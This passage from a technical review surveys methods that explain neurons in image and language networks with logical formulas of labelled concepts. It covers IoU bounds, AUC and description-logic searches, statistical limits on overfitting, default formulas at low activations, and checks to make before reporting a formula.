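Exclusive or shows what can go wrong. "A XOR B" is true where exactly one of the two concepts is present. Writing it with the usual connectives takes each concept twice, so the standard search cannot express it. In the six-location example, c1 is 110011 and c3 is 101011, so "c1 XOR c3" has the mask 011000 and scores 2/3. There are three ways to bound that score:

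| Source of the limits | Largest intersection | Fewest extras | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from OR | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| Intersection from OR, extras from AND NOT | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Derived for XOR | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first bound is below the true score, so a search using it could wrongly discard the formula. The second is safe but excludes nothing. For the third, if the two sides cover a and b of the N_C common locations where the neuron fires, XOR covers at most the smaller of a + b and 2N_C − a − b.

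Relative position is harder to bound with counts. Suppose "A ABOVE B" keeps every location of A that is higher in the image than some location of B. Its mask lies inside A, so it is zero-preserving, but the limits for AND do not apply because A and B need not share any locations. The counts show only that the intersection is at most A's and that the extras could be zero. MMESH's bounding boxes are more useful here, because the formula is empty in any image where B's box lies entirely above A's.

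La Rosa and Gilpin expect specific connectives to add little running time and broad ones to add more, as AND NOT already does. XOR would be broad, and it gives the same result as OR for concepts that never overlap. Adding any fourth connective multiplies the number of length-three formulas by 16/9.

Implication differs because, as explained earlier, it breaks the four-count form of IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that their search could return a suboptimal formula if implication were added, and they want evidence that networks learn such relations before anyone extends the method. Implication would still be useful for at least one reason, because "(A IMPLIES B) AND C" has the same mask as "C AND NOT (A AND NOT B)", one of the forms that the one-at-a-time rule excludes.

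The four counts could be repaired. A formula has the same value at every unannotated location, so a program could count once how many of these locations the neuron fires at and how many it is silent at, then add both totals to the counts for any formula that is true there. The rules for unique locations would also have to be rederived. Beam search would still tend to discard these formulas at the first step. If A covers a tenth of all locations, "A IMPLIES B" covers at least nine tenths, so its IoU with a neuron that fires at 0.5% of locations is at most 0.006.

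### Concepts from a hierarchy

Massidda and Bacciu's *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adds broader concepts to the list. As La Rosa and Gilpin describe it, the method uses an ontology, a formal hierarchy of concepts, to infer, for example, that a region labelled "cat" is also "animal".

A program can build a mask for "animal" before the search by joining the masks of all the animal concepts with OR. This single concept replaces a long chain of ORs, so "animal AND NOT dog" has length two. All the bounds remain admissible because "animal" has a mask like any other concept's.

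The bounds from counts get looser, however, because every location labelled "cat" now has a second annotation, which makes it common instead of unique. In the extended ADE20K, where no concepts overlap, giving every concept one parent would leave no unique locations. The disjoint matrix would partly tighten the bounds again, because cats and cars still never share a pixel. A second table could record which concepts contain which others. If "cat" lies inside "animal", then "cat OR animal" is the same as "animal" and "cat AND animal" is the same as "cat", so the program has exact counts for both.

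### Masks drawn by a segmentation model

La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method uses a segmentation model that takes one or more lists of concepts, such as one of objects and one of colours, and labels each pixel with the most likely concept from each list. The method searches for formulas of up to three concepts using the MMESH-guided beam search with a beam of five.

The bounds are admissible for these masks even if the masks are inaccurate. The tightness of the count-based bounds would depend on the number of lists. With one list, every pixel has exactly one concept, so every location is unique, the bounds are exact, and the sorting method described earlier finds the best formula. With two lists, every pixel has exactly two concepts, so no location is unique. The disjoint matrix then helps only with pairs from the same list.

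Adding a concept can also lower the best score, but only if the existing annotations change. If the user adds "armchair" to a list that contains "chair", some pixels move from the "chair" mask to the "armchair" mask. A formula then needs both concepts to cover the region that "chair" used to cover alone.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared these masks with human annotations on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18, using images from ADE20K and five activation ranges per neuron. The table gives the mean IoU for four of the ranges:

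| Activation range | Human annotations | Open-vocabulary masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest activations) | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest activations) | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The published open-vocabulary results for range 3 repeat those for range 2 in every column, probably because of a copying error. The higher scores in ranges 4 and 5 do not show that the formulas are better, because each method's IoU is measured against its own masks. A segmentation model may make the same mistakes as the network under study, which would raise the overlap.

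### Sentence pairs as locations

Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a network trained on natural language inference. The network takes a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They probed the 1,024 units of its last hidden layer with 10,000 sentence pairs, counting each pair as one location. They kept only the units that fired on at least 500 pairs.

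The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and a set of part-of-speech tags, each with one version for the premise and one for the hypothesis. Four more concepts recorded whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words, bringing the total to a little over 4,000. Mu and Andreas also added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which applies to a single word and is true when any of the five words closest to it in meaning is present. They measured closeness with GloVe, a published set of word vectors. A program can compute the NEIGHBORS masks in advance and treat them as extra concepts, so the operator does not affect the bounds.

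Many of the formulas describe crude rules. Unit 15 fires when the hypothesis mentions eating, sitting or sleeping (IoU 0.239). Unit 870 fires when, among other conditions, "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis (IoU 0.123). The highest-scoring of the four published examples (IoU 0.586) is for a unit that Mu and Andreas label "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes three words from the hypothesis, and a large share of all sentence pairs meet those conditions.

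For the language network, the better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the network was when that unit fired (a correlation of −0.60 with formulas of length three). For the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Mu and Andreas's explanation is that simple word rules can solve the language task only through accidental patterns in the data.

Scores kept rising past length 30, probably because most words occur in few sentence pairs, so each one added with OR covers only a little more of the unit's activity.

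Bounds from counts work poorly on this data. Every word has a part-of-speech tag, so even a very short pair carries several concepts, and no location is unique. Suppose a unit fires on 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and that a formula F and a concept c each cover 1,000 firing pairs and 1,000 silent ones. If F and c are otherwise unrelated, the bounds compare with the true scores as follows:

| Formula | Bound from counts | True IoU |
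|---|---|---|
| F OR c | 2,000 / 3,000 = 0.67 | 1,500 / 3,875 = 0.39 |
| F AND c | 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.50 | 500 / 2,125 = 0.24 |

F alone scores 0.33, so the bounds would not rule out either addition. The disjoint matrix is more useful for rare words. If two words each occur in ten of the 10,000 pairs, the expected number of pairs containing both is only 0.01, so two such words usually never occur together.

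In text, every sentence pair has at least one concept, so there are no unannotated locations and the four-count form of IoU holds even for formulas with IMPLIES or a leading NOT. The same is true of open-vocabulary masks, where every pixel has a label.

Exact scoring is also so fast here that short formulas hardly need a bound. A mask has 10,000 bits, which fit into 157 64-bit machine words. Four thousand concepts give about 580 billion formulas of length three. At four operations per word and ten billion operations a second, a program could score them all in about ten hours per unit. Scoring every formula of length 30 is impossible, and the path bounds would not help, because the 29 largest intersections soon add up to everything the unit fires on.

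### Scores other than IoU

The limits used to compute the IoU bounds also bound any other score that rises as the intersection grows and falls as the extras grow. La Rosa and Gilpin report two such scores alongside IoU: the share of the neuron's firing locations that a formula covers, and the share of the formula's mask where the neuron fires. A program would only have to change the final division to search for either. Neither is a good target alone, since joining enough concepts with OR maximises the first, and a tiny mask can maximise the second.

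Some scores depend on more than these two numbers. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) lists six methods for describing neurons, which together maximise five different scores. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduced one of the six, INVERT, which searches for logical formulas but ranks them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

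INVERT reduces each neuron to one number per image, usually the average of its activation map. It scores a formula by its AUC, the probability that a random image that satisfies the formula activates the neuron more than a random image that does not. A score of 1 means that every image that satisfies the formula activates the neuron more than all the others do, and 0.5 is chance level. The method needs labels for whole images, but no activation threshold or concept masks.

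INVERT uses a beam search that starts from the m concepts and their negations, which gives 2m starting points. At each step, it combines each of the b formulas in the beam with each starting point, using either AND or OR. This produces 4bm candidates per step, compared with roughly 3bm in the standard search. INVERT also discards any formula that too few or too many images satisfy.

Bykov and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories from the word hierarchy WordNet. Their main test covered 50 neurons from each of four networks, with a beam width of three and formulas of one to five concepts. One of the networks was a vision transformer. INVERT doesn't need to map a transformer's activations onto positions in the image, which spatial methods still have no established way to do.

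Without a minimum share of images, the highest AUC usually goes to a single narrow class. Raising the minimum gives broader formulas with lower scores, as for neuron 88 of a ResNet-18:

| Formula | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| (recreational vehicle OR trailer truck) OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |

A bound on IoU can't be relied on as a bound on AUC, because AUC depends on the order of all the activations. Suppose six images activate a neuron at 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1, and the top three count as firing. One formula covers the images at 9 and 3, and another covers those at 7 and 1. Each covers one image that fires the neuron and one that doesn't, so both have an IoU of 1/4, but their AUCs are 6/8 and 2/8. The counts are the same for both formulas, so they can't determine AUC, and an IoU bound of 1/4 would be far below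 the first formula's AUC.

A bound for AUC would have to start from ranks. If p of n images satisfy a formula and no activations tie, then

AUC = (R − p(p + 1)/2) / (p(n − p))

where R is the sum of those images' ranks, counted from the lowest activation. For two concepts that never overlap, OR simply adds their values of R and p, much as it adds unique counts. ImageNet's classes do not overlap and all have 50 images, so the best way to join k classes with OR is to take the k classes with the highest individual AUCs. Only the broader categories and the negations require a search.

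The two scores favour very different formulas. Bykov and colleagues ran both searches on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, with up to three concepts:

| Search maximises | Mean AUC | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| IoU | 0.818 | 0.085 |

The AUC formulas have nearly perfect AUC scores, yet they overlap with almost none of the locations where the neurons fire. A formula can reach an AUC of 1 by covering only one image, if that image activates the neuron most.

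Output neurons allow a partial test because each has a known class. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of output neurons, and Network Dissection did so for 19% to 20%. The setting favours INVERT, because an output neuron has one value per image and Network Dissection had to use masks made from bounding boxes. The methods were nearly equal on two segmentation networks, whose outputs are spatial, with 99% against 95% on one and 95% each on the other.

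### Formulas in description logic

Description logic is a family of formal languages used for ontologies. It can describe things by their relations to other things, as in "an image that contains some animal other than a dog". Concept induction takes positive examples, negative examples and a knowledge base, and looks for a description-logic expression that covers the positives and none of the negatives. For a neuron, the positives are images that activate it strongly and the negatives are images that activate it weakly.

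The usual score is accuracy, the share of examples that the expression classifies correctly. Accuracy rises as the expression covers more positive examples and falls as it covers more negative ones, so counts could in principle give a bound on it, but a bound on IoU could not be used directly.

The best-known system, DL-Learner, works by refinement. It takes a candidate expression, generates variations of it, tests them and continues from the best. Each test calls a reasoner, a program that derives what follows logically from the knowledge base. The tests are exact, but if the search runs out of time, the best expression it has found may not be the best possible.

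*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) presented a faster system called ECII. It calls the reasoner once, to record which classes each example belongs to, and then uses only set operations. ECII first builds clauses of up to three classes, such as "A AND NOT (B OR C)", and keeps the 50 most accurate. It then joins up to three of these with OR and keeps only the best. Like beam search, it can drop a clause that would have been useful later. But because it joins finished clauses, it can produce "(A AND NOT B) OR (C AND NOT D)", which the one-at-a-time rule excludes.

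Sarker and Hitzler compared the systems on four problems made from ADE20K's image annotations:

| Statements in the knowledge base | DL-Learner, seconds | DL-Learner, accuracy | ECII, seconds | ECII, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,714 | 577 | 0.926 | 2 | 0.416 |
| 7,300 | 983 | 1.000 | 21 | 0.673 |
| 12,193 | 4,500 (time limit) | 0.375 | 51 | 0.937 |
| 47,468 | 4,500 (time limit) | 0.375 | 116 | 0.660 (approximate) |

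On the two smaller problems, ECII is far faster than DL-Learner but much less accurate. On the two larger ones, DL-Learner had barely begun its search when time ran out, and it returned an expression that means little more than "an image that contains something". If that expression covers every example, then 37.5% of the examples were positive, and an expression that covers no examples would score 0.625, only slightly below ECII's 0.660 on the largest problem.

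Researchers first used ECII for neurons because of its speed. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) needed a fast system because its knowledge base was a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. The labels can be very short, such as the conjunction "footboard AND chain" for neuron 49 in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024).

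Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, returned to DL-Learner but used ranges of image measurements as concepts. They described small patches of crop and plant images by 338 measurements of texture, edges, colour and similar properties, and divided the values into ranges. They studied three layers in each of four convolutional networks, selecting 50 channels per layer whose activations varied widely and correlated with the network's confidence.

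DL-Learner found the expressions on 70% of the data, and Dalal and colleagues tested them on the other 30%. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a feature, 27.4% passed. The rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones, perhaps because deep channels respond to objects that texture and edge measurements describe badly. These rates do not apply to whole layers because the channels were selected. Still, the held-out test is stricter than the check in the IoU searches, which score each formula on the images they used to choose it.

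## Deciding whether the highest-scoring formula is worth reporting

The optimal search can prove that a formula has the highest IoU in its space. Whether that formula describes the neuron well is a separate question, because IoU is only one measure of fit, and the search computes it on only one set of images. For unit 41 of ResNet-18, the higher score comes with the stranger formula:

| Search | Formula for unit 41 | IoU |
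|---|---|---|
| Beam | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 |
| Optimal | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |

Apart from the rubble, the beam formula makes sense, since butcher's shops contain meat. Pink mountains have no obvious connection to either. The optimal formula scores 0.0004 higher, or roughly four more firing locations for every 10,000 in the union. Unit 26 of AlexNet is similar. Its optimal formula, "(purple AND ceiling) OR pool table", scores 0.0377, and the beam formula, "(pool table OR ball pit) OR day care center", scores 0.0370.

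La Rosa and Gilpin reply that optimality is a property of the search, unrelated to how interpretable the result is. They see the optimal formula as a reference for judging approximations, since knowing the highest possible score lets researchers measure how far short a faster method falls, or how much overlap is lost with a more readable kind of explanation. For unit 41, the beam formula scores 0.6% lower than the optimal one. They also say that a higher IoU makes an explanation more faithful to the neuron, but a proof of optimality cannot establish that.

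### Why longer formulas score higher

When a formula's IoU is low, adding a part with OR can raise it even if that part fits the neuron badly. The IoU rises whenever the part adds firing and silent locations in a ratio higher than the current IoU.

In the optimal formula for unit 41, "pink AND mountain" must add at least 0.0691 locations where the neuron fires for each one where it doesn't, or "butcher's shop" alone would score higher. The neuron therefore fires at 6.5% or more of the added locations. This is at least about 13 times its average rate of 0.5%, so the overlap is greater than it would be if the activations were spread evenly. But the neuron could still be inactive at more than 90% of the added locations.

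La Rosa and colleagues warn that lengthening a formula can raise its IoU artificially. Even with no limit on length, the score would usually stay below 1, the ceiling that La Rosa and Gilpin give, because no formula can separate two locations with the same labels. For example, if a neuron fires only at the handle of a white mug, and every pixel of the mug has the same two labels, "mug" and "white", any formula covers either the whole mug or none of it.

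Longer formulas can raise the score even for a neuron that fires at random. Suppose a neuron fires at a share p of all locations, whatever the image shows, and a formula covers a share q. The two masks overlap at about pq of the locations, so

expected IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

If a neuron's firing is unrelated to the concepts, a formula's expected score rises with the fraction of locations the formula covers, and equals the neuron's firing rate when the formula covers everything. The formula with the largest mask therefore has the highest expected score, and adding concepts with OR enlarges the mask. If the neuron fires at 0.5% of locations, the expected score never exceeds 0.005, far below the usual cut-off of 0.04. If it fires at 20% of locations, a formula that covers half of all locations scores about 0.17 by chance.

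### Default formulas at low activations

Chance matters more when researchers look beyond the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues used k-means clustering to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a formula for each range. The formulas often differed. For neuron 455 of ResNet-18, all five formulas described streets, but in more specific settings as the activations rose. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and found related concepts across all five ranges in only about 15% of them, though they stress that this judgement is subjective.

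The averages for ResNet-18 were:

| Activation range | IoU | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest activation range has the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. Most are defaults such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across neurons. La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, where every range received formulas of this kind. They concluded that the search defaults to these formulas when activations are random, and they call the ranges that receive them unspecialised. Based on the calculation for random firing, colours probably appear because a few common ones joined by OR cover a large part of most images.

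Defaults occur where activations are close to zero, which isn't always the lowest range. It is the lowest range in the ResNet-18 layer because that layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU, where values near zero fell in the middle range. That range was unspecialised for 95% of neurons, compared with 5% for the lowest and highest ranges.

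An IoU of 0.27 in one range is therefore not better than 0.09 in another, and the 0.04 cut-off does not apply to wide ranges.

A default formula also doesn't mean that the network ignores those activations. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, masking any of the other four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, and masking the usual top 0.5% changed 12.9%. A formula for the strongest activations leaves out much of what affects the network's output, and the available concepts barely describe the lowest range.

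### Fitting accidents of the probing dataset

A search that compares billions of formulas can find one that fits well only because of which images are in the dataset. If a few photographs of pink mountains happen to activate unit 41, a formula that includes pink mountains scores slightly higher, even if other photographs of pink mountains would not activate the unit.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on this error. They treat the probing dataset as a random sample from a larger population of inputs, and ask how far a score on the sample can be from the score on the population. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

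√( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

for all candidates at once, where K is the number of candidates and n is the number of sampled inputs in the union of the two masks. With δ at 0.05 and 10,000 independent inputs in the union, the formula gives these limits:

| Candidates | K | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Broden's single concepts | 1,198 | 0.023 |
| Broden's formulas of up to three concepts | 15.4 billion | 0.037 |
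| Mu and Andreas's formulas of up to ten concepts | 5 × 10³⁴ | 0.065 |

The limit grows slowly with K, which is inside a logarithm, but neurons' scores are only about 0.05 to 0.1. For formulas of length three, reducing the gap to 0.0004, the margin for unit 41, would take about 85 million independent inputs. Pixels in the same photograph are far from independent, so the number of independent inputs is closer to the number of images, and Broden has far fewer than 85 million images.

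These limits are pessimistic because they allow for the worst case at every score and, as Yan and colleagues note, do not use relations between concepts. Given these limits, a very small advantage needs a separate test, but it is not necessarily due to chance.

This result gives beam search no better guarantee than the optimal search, since K must count every formula the search could have returned on some other sample. In practice, however, beam search scores fewer formulas on any one sample, so it has fewer chances to find one that scores well by luck. The optimal search's formula always scores at least as high as beam search's on the images used in the search, but it could score lower on new images.

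The direct test is to score both formulas on images that neither search has used. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend separate datasets for finding an explanation and for evaluating it. La Rosa and Gilpin's published scores come from the same images that their searches used, so it is unknown how many of the optimal formulas would still score higher on new images.

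Yan and colleagues also use bootstrapping to test how much an explanation depends on the particular images. They draw images at random, with replacement, from the probing dataset until they have a new dataset of the same size, run the method on it, and repeat. For neurons of a ResNet-50, they used 100 such datasets and reported the smallest set of labels that accounted for at least 95 of the runs. They found Network Dissection's labels more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words through a model trained on images and captions.

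The probability guarantee for these sets of labels relies on a proof that treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images. The proof also assumes that the right label beats every other by a fixed margin, but that margin is close to zero when labels nearly tie. The sets are more useful for measuring stability than for giving a probability of being right.

### What IoU combines and what it leaves out

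La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several other measures alongside IoU. Three are especially useful for judging a formula:

- **Detection accuracy** is the share of the formula's mask where the neuron fires in the chosen range.
- **Activation coverage** is the share of the neuron's activation mask that the formula covers.
- **Label masking** compares the neuron's activations on the original images with its activations after the program hides everything outside the formula's mask. The score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of activations are proportional.

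IoU depends only on detection accuracy, D, and activation coverage, A:

1/IoU = 1/D + 1/A − 1

Very different formulas can have the same IoU. A score of about 0.08 could come from a formula that is right 15% of the time and covers 15% of the activations, or from one that is right 80% of the time and covers 8%.

For ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues compared Network Dissection's single concepts with formulas of three concepts from beam search:

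| Measure (mean) | Single concept | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Activation coverage | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Label masking | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The rise in IoU may simply reflect the formulas' greater length, or formulas may balance detection accuracy and activation coverage better. A concept with a detection accuracy of 0.25 and an activation coverage of 0.05 has an IoU of 0.04. If both values are 0.15, their average is the same, but the IoU is 0.08. Better balance is consistent with the fall in standard deviation, from 0.15 to 0.10 for detection accuracy and from 0.17 to 0.10 for activation coverage. Some of the gain may therefore be a real improvement that the averages don't show.

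Label masking is the only one of these measures that changes the network's input, and its score fell slightly. But it is biased towards scene labels, which made up most of the explanations Network Dissection found here. A scene label covers the whole image, so masking hides nothing. The measure also uses cosine similarity, which ignores overall strength, so a neuron still scores 1 if masking halves all its activations.

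Oikarinen and colleagues tested detection accuracy, activation coverage, IoU and 15 other measures by damaging the labels of concepts that described neurons well. In one test they deleted a random half of a concept's labels, which made the concept too specific. In the other they added random labels until it had twice as many, which made it too general. A sound measure should fall both times:

| Measure | Neurons whose score fell, labels deleted | Neurons whose score fell, labels added |
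|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy (precision) | 46% | 99.8% |
| Activation coverage (recall) | 99% | 0% |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% |

IoU passed both tests, so it is a reasonable score to maximise, but correlation was better at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the measures on neurons whose function they knew, and correlation averaged 0.88 and IoU 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that IoU loses useful information by turning activations into 0s and 1s. Their tests use one activation for each input, so they do not measure what IoU gains from comparing locations within an image.

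### Testing a formula on generated images

Some descriptions cover combinations of concepts that the probing dataset lacks. CoSy, which Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests descriptions on new images. A text-to-image model generates images from the description, and CoSy compares the neuron's average activation on each one with its activations on ordinary control images. One score is the AUC for using the neuron's activation to distinguish generated images from control images. The other is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation for the control images.

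Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output neurons, whose correct labels they knew. For ResNet-18, the correct label had a mean AUC of 0.98 and a random label had 0.47, close to chance. When they used CoSy to evaluate existing description methods, the descriptions were generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones.

CoSy is poor at detecting what a description omits. If a neuron fires on dogs and cats, generated images of dogs will activate it strongly, so "dog" scores well even though it leaves out cats. Both of CoSy's scores failed the deleted-label test of Oikarinen and colleagues, who argue that tests on generated images favour descriptions that are too specific, because each prompt labels only the images generated from it.

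This matters for formulas joined by OR, which Oikarinen and colleagues say are commonly used to model neurons that respond to several things. Generated images can show whether each part of such a formula activates the neuron, but not whether a part is missing. For unit 41, a researcher could generate separate images of pink mountains and butcher's shops. If both activate the neuron, it may have two unrelated roles, or it may respond to something they share, such as a reddish texture, for which Broden has no label. Comparing pink mountains with grey ones, and with smooth pink objects, would help distinguish these explanations.

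Generated images could also help choose between formulas with identical masks by showing combinations of concepts that Broden lacks, such as a ball pit in a dining room.

### Checks before reporting a formula

Most of these checks take little time compared with the search:

1. **Hold out images.** Split the probing dataset by image before the search, since pixels from one photograph should not be in both parts. Choose the activation threshold and the formula on one part, then report the IoU on the other.
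2. **Compare close rivals.** Keep the other high-scoring formulas and score them on the held-out images as well. If a more readable formula does about as well there, report it with its score and the optimal one.
3. **Resample the difference.** Running the optimal search on 100 resampled versions of Broden would take about 160 hours per neuron, and the MMESH-guided beam search about three. To compare two known formulas, a program only has to store each one's intersection and union for every image, add up the counts for each resample, and record which formula wins. This takes seconds, but it cannot reveal a third formula that would have won on some resamples.
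4. **Remove each part.** Delete one concept or bracketed part at a time and record the change in held-out IoU. For a part joined with OR, also report how often the neuron fires at the locations that only this part covers. A part that adds almost nothing should not shape the reader's idea of the neuron.
5. **Search an untrained copy.** Run the same search on a network with the same architecture and random weights, using activation ranges chosen in the same way. If the formula also turns up there, it is probably a default.
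6. **Report the components and the range.** Give detection accuracy and activation coverage next to the IoU, and state which activations the formula describes. "Fires on tables in dining rooms" is too strong for a formula that covers a tenth of the top 0.5% of activations.
7. **Test the surprising part on new images.** Use photographs or generated images that separate the formula from its closest rival, and include cases where the formula predicts that the neuron stays silent.
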